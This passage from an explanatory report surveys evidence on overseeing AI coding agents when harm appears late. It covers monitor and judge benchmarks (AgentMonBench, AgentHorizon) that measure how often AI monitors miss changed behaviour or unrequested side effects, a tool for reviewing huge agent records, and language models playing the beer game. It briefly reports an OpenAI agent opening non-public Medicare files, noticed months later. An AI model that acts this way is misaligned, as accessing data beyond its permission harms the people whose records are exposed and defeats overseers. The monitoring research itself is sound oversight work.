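Much of the rise in warnings also came from having more code. When He and colleagues adjusted for project size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but still increased complexity by about 9 per cent. Neither measure counts failures, since a warning may be a false alarm and complex code may work well.

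Adopters chose to use Cursor, so this is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial. The results were stronger in projects where Cursor users had written most of the code, which makes a coincidence less likely.

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) notes that earlier research mostly judged AI-written code when it was new and gave little attention to its long-term maintenance. In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to fill part of this gap by having agents redo fixes that people made before 2021 and comparing how quickly quality problems grow from one release to the next.

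They have published the plan but no results. Under the plan, each agent starts from the code as human developers left it, so the study could add up the flaws in many separate fixes and still miss what happens when an agent has to build on its own earlier flaws, as Patel and colleagues' agents did.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

The problems in the Cursor projects appeared late, but people can misjudge even a result that arrives within hours. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers. They did 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI tools on each task.

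The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they thought it had cut their time by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI.

Delay can't explain this error, since each task took a couple of hours and the developers knew when they had finished. But they couldn't see how long the same task would have taken without AI, and overseers usually lack this comparison too.

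The trial measured an immediate effect and people's beliefs about it, so it offers no evidence about maintenance. The possible explanations He and colleagues list for its result include over-optimism, unreliable AI output and difficult tasks.

The slowdown may be out of date. In a follow-up that METR described in February 2026, developers from the first trial seemed to be about 18 per cent faster with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4 per cent faster, though both estimates were also consistent with no effect. Many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so METR considered the figures unreliable and thought the true gain was probably larger. The follow-up doesn't show that developers have become better at estimating how much time AI saves them.

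### Finding the decisions that need checking

An overseer who can't read everything needs to know where to look. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark called AgentMonBench to test whether AI monitors can tell her. It contains three sets of 100 software tasks:

- *Missing requirements.* The researchers deleted requirements from a project's instructions, 484 in all. The monitor has to find the choices in the code that the remaining instructions don't cover.
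- *Changed behaviour.* The researchers changed five documented behaviours in each project without causing any existing test to fail. The monitor has to find the changes.
- *Real sessions.* The monitor reads a real user's session with a coding agent, up to the point where the user objected to something. It has to pick out the decision that the user should have checked.

Sun and colleagues tested eight models, first with the ordinary records and then with a method of their own that sorts the records into linked activities and attaches the evidence to each. All scores run from 0 to 1:

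| Task | Ordinary records, worst to best model | Sorted records, worst to best model |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the missing requirements | 0.12 to 0.49 | 0.22 to 0.56 |
| Locate the changed code | 0.17 to 0.51 | 0.23 to 0.61 |
| Identify the decision the user questioned | 0.26 to 0.51 | 0.28 to 0.52 |
| Cite at least one correct piece of evidence for that decision | 0.34 to 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.61 |

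Sorting the records helped in most cases, but even the best monitors missed a lot. They also did worse on longer records. When Sun and colleagues divided the real sessions into thirds by length, three of the models cited a correct piece of evidence in an average of 67 per cent of the shortest sessions but only 42 per cent of the longest. Length may not be the only reason, because longer sessions may also contain harder decisions.

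In AgentMonBench's real sessions, the monitor never sees the user's objection, so its ratings resemble forecasts that the researchers later check against what happened. But the user objected during the same session, so the correct answers can't include harm that nobody noticed until the following month. A monitor could get a perfect score and still miss every slow problem. AgentMonBench therefore tests immediate review, with a short look ahead in one of its three sets.

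### Runs that look complete

AI judges increasingly decide whether an agent succeeded, for evaluation or training. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested these judges on recordings of people working at a computer, with a median length of 121 steps. Annotators wrote pairs of instructions that differed in one important detail and recorded themselves carrying out both. The researchers then created failures by matching each recording with the other instruction, so that the person appears to finish the job but gets that detail wrong.

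The benchmark has 523 successes and 850 failures. The table shows how some of the judges did on the 528 hardest cases. Some judges could use tools to look through the record, while others received it all at once.

| Judge | Successes it accepted | Failures it rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with tools | 72% | 90% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools | 66% | 90% | 78% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, whole record | 94% | 62% | 78% |
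| Claude Opus 4.7 with tools | 77% | 75% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5, whole record | 56% | 81% | 69% |

Two judges with the same average can make opposite kinds of mistakes. Suppose an overseer uses GPT-5.5 with tools to check 1,000 runs as hard as these, of which 100 are failures. The judge would reject 90 of the failures but also about 254 of the 900 successes, so only about a quarter of its rejections would be correct. Qwen would wrongly reject about 56 successes, but it would accept 38 or 39 failures, compared with 10 for GPT-5.5.

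The judges had the most trouble with unrequested side effects. In one recording, someone finished a project-management task but posted the update to a channel for the entire staff. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the run and GPT-5.5 rejected it. GPT-5.5 rejected the run and named the right type of mistake in only 24 per cent of these failures, compared with 78 per cent of cases where the main goal had failed. No other judge scored above 12 per cent on side effects. These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat, because a judge also scored zero if it rejected the run but classified the side effect as a misunderstanding.

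People find this kind of review hard too. The recordings last about 12 minutes on average, and the firm that produced them reported about three hours of review for each one. Reviewers still couldn't settle their doubts about 327 of the 850 recordings in which annotators had set out to follow the instruction. The researchers excluded those 327 and didn't measure how often independent reviewers agreed.

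AgentHorizon tests only immediate review, because everything a judge needs is already in the record. The failures it includes are also near misses that the researchers constructed, so its results may not apply to agents that gradually drift from a goal.

### Records too long to read

The records in both benchmarks are short by the standards of recent agents. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to write a machine-learning paper. It generated almost 13 million tokens (pieces of words), 89 per cent of them through 79 helper agents. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 650 hours, or 16 working weeks, to read them all.

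Transect, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses AI models to label each stage of a run and links every label to the original text. In this case, the labels suggested that the agents spent most of their effort on operational work and producing the manuscript, and did little sustained work on forming hypotheses. A reader of the finished paper could easily have missed this.

Pilditch and colleagues didn't test whether reviewers make better judgements with the tool. They warn that several AI judges can agree on a label and still be wrong, so a person has to check important labels against the original text. Long runs also leave less money for repeats, without which a reviewer can't easily tell a lasting weakness from bad luck.

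An action can go unnoticed long after it takes effect if nobody reads the record closely. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reportedly opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI learned of it only in August. This was an information delay, because the action took effect immediately and OpenAI found out late.

The case is an example of late discovery, but it can't show how long discovery usually takes, because any list of known incidents leaves out those nobody has found yet. It also can't show whether a reviewer who saw the step in June would have stopped it.

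### How the five predictions fare

None of these studies clearly contradicts a prediction, mainly because none of them put one to a proper test.

| Prediction about overseers | Result so far | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| They will favour actions that look good at once | Indirect support | Cursor's speed faded while complexity stayed, but nobody recorded how people rated it at each stage |
| They will correct again before earlier corrections have worked | Untested | No study tracked repeated corrections |
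| They will overlook harm that builds up slowly | Untested | AI monitors miss problems in long records, but the problems didn't build up over time |
| They will blame outside events for effects of their own instructions | Untested | No study asked people to explain a late failure |
| Experience will raise their confidence more than their accuracy | Mixed and indirect | Experienced developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed, but regular AI users may write slightly better code with it |

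The evidence supports only the premise of the first prediction, that quick gains can come with lasting drawbacks. Borg and colleagues found no such drawback after one hand-over, so overseers who approve quickly won't always be wrong.

The evidence on experience is mixed. The developers in METR's trial knew their projects well and still misjudged AI's effect after finishing the tasks, but the trial didn't compare them with beginners or ask how sure they were. In Borg and colleagues' experiment, code from regular AI users still scored about 0.1 points out of 10 higher than code written without AI after someone else had extended it. The difference is tiny, and the regular users had chosen to work with AI, so they may have differed in other ways. But the result is a reason to doubt that experience with AI only makes people overconfident.

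## AI models as players of the same delayed-feedback tasks

An AI judge can help an overseer with harm that develops slowly only if it handles delay better than she does. Researchers have begun to test whether language models can by giving them the tasks that people found hard. Most have used the beer game, in which human players order too much because they neglect the beer already on its way.

### Four copies of one model

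In a study from May 2026, Long and colleagues gave all four positions in the beer supply chain to copies of the same model. Each week a copy received a short text with its stock, its backlog, the latest order and the costs and delays, and replied with the number of cases it wanted. The copies couldn't communicate. The researchers compared the chain's total cost over 20 weeks with the costs of 12 student teams at Georgia Tech, more than 100 students in all. They ran the models without help, with a limit on spending, with a weekly report of what customers were buying, and with both:

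| Players | No help | Spending limit | Customer demand shared | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | $11,743 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | $4,351 | $4,383 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | $1,608 | $1,765 | $1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | $1,235 | $1,559 | $1,063 |
| Qwen | $728 | $708 | $678 | $652 |
| Student teams, average | $3,207 | | | |

The best set-up's costs were 80 per cent lower than the average student team's, but much of that gap comes from a few teams with very high costs. Four of the 11 teams in the average had costs above $4,700, while the median team's cost was $1,735 and the best team's was $696. (The researchers left out a twelfth team, whose costs reached $208,920.) The best set-up's costs were about 62 per cent lower than the median team's, and GPT-5 mini without help did worse than the median team. These comparisons are rough because they set the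 models' averages against the students' median.

Long and colleagues write that many earlier models incurred costs an order of magnitude higher than the students' costs. Their own figures show a smaller gap, from 2.2 times the students' costs for GPT-4o mini to 3.7 times for Llama 3.3 70B.

It is also unclear which model won. The main text gives its name as Qwen-3 4B, but the appendix lists Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, an older model without special training in step-by-step reasoning. Long and colleagues conclude that a model's reasoning ability matters more than anything else. That conclusion would be hard to maintain if the older model played.

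### Spending limits, shared data and further training

The spending limit stopped a copy from placing huge orders when it ran out of beer. It helped most with the models most prone to such orders, cutting costs over 20 weeks by 41 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick but only 3 per cent for Qwen. In a 25-week game, it cut Qwen's average cost by 22 per cent and the cost of its worst run by 45 per cent.

Like a benchmark rule, the limit improves results without teaching the model anything. The researchers also set it at twice the total demand over the whole game, which a real warehouse wouldn't know in advance. Long and colleagues accept that a firm would have to guess the right limit. A limit that is too loose gives little protection, and one that is too tight prevents a sensible response to a real rise in demand.

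Sharing current customer demand lowered costs for every model in the table that received it. It kept the three copies further up the chain from mistaking one another's excess orders for customer demand. Adding a five-week history and an analysis of how much demand varied cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69 per cent, but newer models did worse with the extra material than with current demand alone. Telling the copies how much beer was in stock or on its way helped little and often made the swings larger. Showing a model its supply line therefore doesn't ensure that it uses the information, and the same was true of the people in Sterman's investment experiment.

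Rewording the goal from minimising total cost to minimising a weighted average of backlog and holding costs cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44 per cent. In Long and colleagues' figures, costs rose by 22 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 70 per cent for Qwen, and fell by 15 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, though they call the effect on newer models negligible. Rewording that leaves the task the same shouldn't change costs this much for a player with a sound ordering policy.

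Further training changed the policy itself. Qwen played many simulated games in which customer demand varied at random. After each game, the researchers scored each order by the costs its position incurred from that week to the end, and compared it with orders placed by the same position in the same week of other games. Training then made the better orders more likely. Because the score covered the rest of the game, an order that filled the shelf this week but caused a surplus two months later scored poorly.

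In the 25-week game, training reduced Qwen's average cost from $1,585 to $952 and its worst result in 30 runs from $2,847 to $1,353. It trained on random demand and was tested on the standard jump from 4 cases to 8, so it had learned more than one demand pattern. But the delays and the chain's structure were the same in training and testing.

When the researchers trained a separate model for each position on that position's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. They attribute this to the lack of shared learning and system-wide cost information. But their successful version also scored each order by a single position's costs. The benefit may have come mainly from training one model on all four positions' games, in which case a firm might not need to know its partners' costs to get it.

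### Thirty runs of an identical game

Average costs don't show how much a model's results vary between identical runs. Over 20 weeks, the standard deviation of total cost ranged from 13 per cent of the average for GPT-4o mini, which did consistently badly, to 46 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick.

Long and colleagues call the growth of this variation agent bullwhip. To measure it, they calculate the variance of one position's order in one week, say the distributor's in week 15, across 30 runs of the same game. With Qwen, the variance grew from the retailer up to the factory and from week to week. It grew even when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, so the variation must have come from the copies themselves.

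A simplified mathematical model shows how small inconsistencies can build up. Each position forecasts its sales and orders enough to bring its stock and supply line up to a target, which shifts a little at random every week. The variance of orders at position k, counting the retailer as 1, is then at least

2σ² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γ^(k−1)), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ).

Here σ² is the variance of the random shifts, θ is how many weeks of forecast sales the target covers, and λ is how far the forecast moves towards the latest order. If θ is 3 and λ is 0.2, Γ is 2.6. With these values, if the random shifts at each position have a standard deviation of one case, the standard deviation of orders is at least 1.4 cases for the retailer and at least 7.5 for the factory.

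The positions in this model take full account of the beer on order, so a chain can become unstable through inconsistency alone, without Sterman's error. The proof allows negative orders, so it is a better guide to the mechanism than to the size of the swings in a real game.

Long and colleagues tried to reduce the inconsistency by asking the model for each order 10 times, then 100 times, and using the most common answer. The variation hardly changed. They conclude that the untrained model has no stable policy that voting could uncover, and that it makes systematic mistakes such as overreacting to backlogs. If AI judges behave the same way, an overseer may gain little by asking one judge about a risky action a hundred times instead of once.

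### Supply line neglect in newer models

Long and colleagues did not estimate how much of the supply line their models took into account. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) fitted an ordering rule much like Sterman's to the orders of four models: DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1, and the stronger reasoners DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. Customers bought between 0 and 8 cases at random each week, as in Croson and Donohue's experiments. Thirty-two teams played each version for 20 weeks.

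All four models gave less weight to beer on order than to beer in stock, and all four produced a bullwhip effect. A simple rule that tracked recent demand produced no significant bullwhip effect in the same game. The models were steadier than people, though. This table compares the median variance of orders with results from a 2023 replication of the human experiment at two universities:

| Players | Stocks hidden | Stocks shared |
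|---|---|---|
| People, two universities | 20.5 and 30.9 | 17.6 and 19.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 |

The averages differ far more than the medians because a few human teams placed enormous orders. Models seem to avoid most of the worst human results but still show the underlying error.

Jiang and colleagues also put one strong reasoning model in a chain of weaker ones. When it played the wholesaler, distributor or factory, it lowered its own costs but raised the chain's total cost. They call this self-interested behaviour, but the rules of their game rewarded each player for minimising its own cost, so the models may just have been following instructions. Sharing stock figures removed the problem.

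Models may not use shared stock figures as well as this suggests. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, tested whether 11 models would reproduce the results of nine human experiments, including Croson and Donohue's finding that shared stock figures reduce the swings in orders. In their main results, only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini reproduced that finding. With GPT-4, sharing steadied the retailer's and wholesaler's orders, but the distributor's and factory's orders varied wildly, the reverse of the human pattern.

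DeepSeek-V3 clearly benefited from shared figures in Jiang and colleagues' game but not in Zhang and colleagues'. Jiang and colleagues told the models to reason step by step, ran shorter games and had about three times as many teams, while Zhang and colleagues switched off any reasoning modes and required stronger statistical evidence. Zhang and colleagues were also testing how closely models imitate people, and a model can fail that test by playing better than people do.

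### Good at one task and poor at the next

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, gave five models several inventory tasks besides the beer game. In one, a single model restocks a product whose deliveries take an unpredictable time to arrive. Another has a central warehouse that supplies several small ones. The table gives average cost per period, which can be compared down a column but not across it:

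| Model | Beer game | Random delivery times | Warehouse network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.7 | 794 | 1,048 |
| GPT-4o | 15.1 | 1,090 | 1,498 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.7 | 332 | 879 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 21.3 | 649 | 1,779 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 30.4 | 542 | 1,549 |

GPT-4.1 had the lowest costs in both of the other tasks but came only third in the beer game. GPT-4o came second in the beer game and last in the task with random delivery times. Gemini did worst in the beer game, although it had done best in a one-off ordering problem where nothing carries over to the next period. A model's good score in one task with delays is therefore weak evidence of how it will do in another.

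All five models showed the bullwhip effect, and sharing information reduced it. But GPT-4o responded to the extra information by following its partners' orders, which removed the swings in orders without showing that it understood the supply chain. Zhao and colleagues tested only remedies that change what a model is told, and they suggest trying further training next.

Models can also be slow to notice change. In one of the experiments Zhang and colleagues repeated, a forecaster predicts next week's demand from the past 30 weeks. The researchers estimate how much of each forecasting error the forecaster carries into the next forecast. When demand only fluctuates around a fixed level, the best share is 0, and people's share was 0.59 compared with 0.16 for GPT-4. When the level keeps shifting, the best share is 0.94, and people's share was 0.89 compared with 0.33 for GPT-4. An AI judge with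 this habit would overreact less than a person to one bad week, but might take much longer to recognise that an update had changed the agent.

Longer business simulations test more skills at once. In Vending-Bench, from Andon Labs, a model runs a vending machine business for months of simulated time. It has to find suppliers, order stock that takes days to arrive, set prices and pay a daily fee. A high final balance is evidence that a model can stay on task, but a low one could result from a forgotten order, a bad price or an expensive supplier. The score therefore can't isolate how the model handles delay.

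These results will date quickly. None of the four studies tested a model released after GPT-5 in August 2025, and replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut beer game costs by 70 per cent, so newer models may play much better. But stronger reasoning had not removed supply line neglect in GPT-5, so the neglect may persist in newer models.

### Models that have read about the game

The beer game has appeared in textbooks and articles for decades, usually with the same jump in demand. Long and colleagues' prompt tells the model that it is playing the Beer Distribution Game. A model that has memorized the jump can prepare for it, as the students who played the same game 20 times learned to do. Long and colleagues' comparison of the model with the student teams can't separate this advantage from skill.

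What the models remember from training probably doesn't fully explain their results. Llama 3.3 70B must have seen plenty of writing about the beer game too, and it did far worse than the students. In Jiang and colleagues' version, customers bought at random, so remembering a demand pattern was useless. Remembering the game's main lesson, to count the beer on order, would still have helped, but the models neglected this supply line.

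Researchers could test whether a model is relying on its memory of the beer game by presenting the same system as, for example, a hospital's blood supply, with different delays and a fall in demand instead of a rise. If the model's advantage over people shrank, its beer game score would be a poor guide to its performance in unfamiliar systems, where most agents that need oversight work.

### From placing orders to judging an agent

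A model that controlled every simulated supply chain perfectly might still judge another agent badly. In the beer game, it knows the delays and the cost of each mistake, and it makes only one kind of decision. A judge of the shop's software agent would have to find the dropped address check among thousands of steps, realise that wrong addresses will accumulate, and estimate the harm without being given a price for it. In the tests on recorded computer work, AI judges missed side effects that were visible in the record.

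The training that worked well for Qwen would also be hard to copy. It required a simulator that could play a game to the end and calculate the cost of every order, and a simulated shop would leave out any harm its developer hadn't thought of.

A poor player could still be a good judge, however, if it is easier to recognise a bad order than to choose a good one. Researchers could test this with the beer game by showing a model the first ten weeks of another player's game and asking which order would end up costing the most. They could then replace each order in turn with a better one, replay the game and compare the savings with the model's answer. If the model's accuracy fell as the delays got longer, an overseer would have a reason to distrust it on harm that takes a long time to appear, even if it had kept its own costs low as a player.
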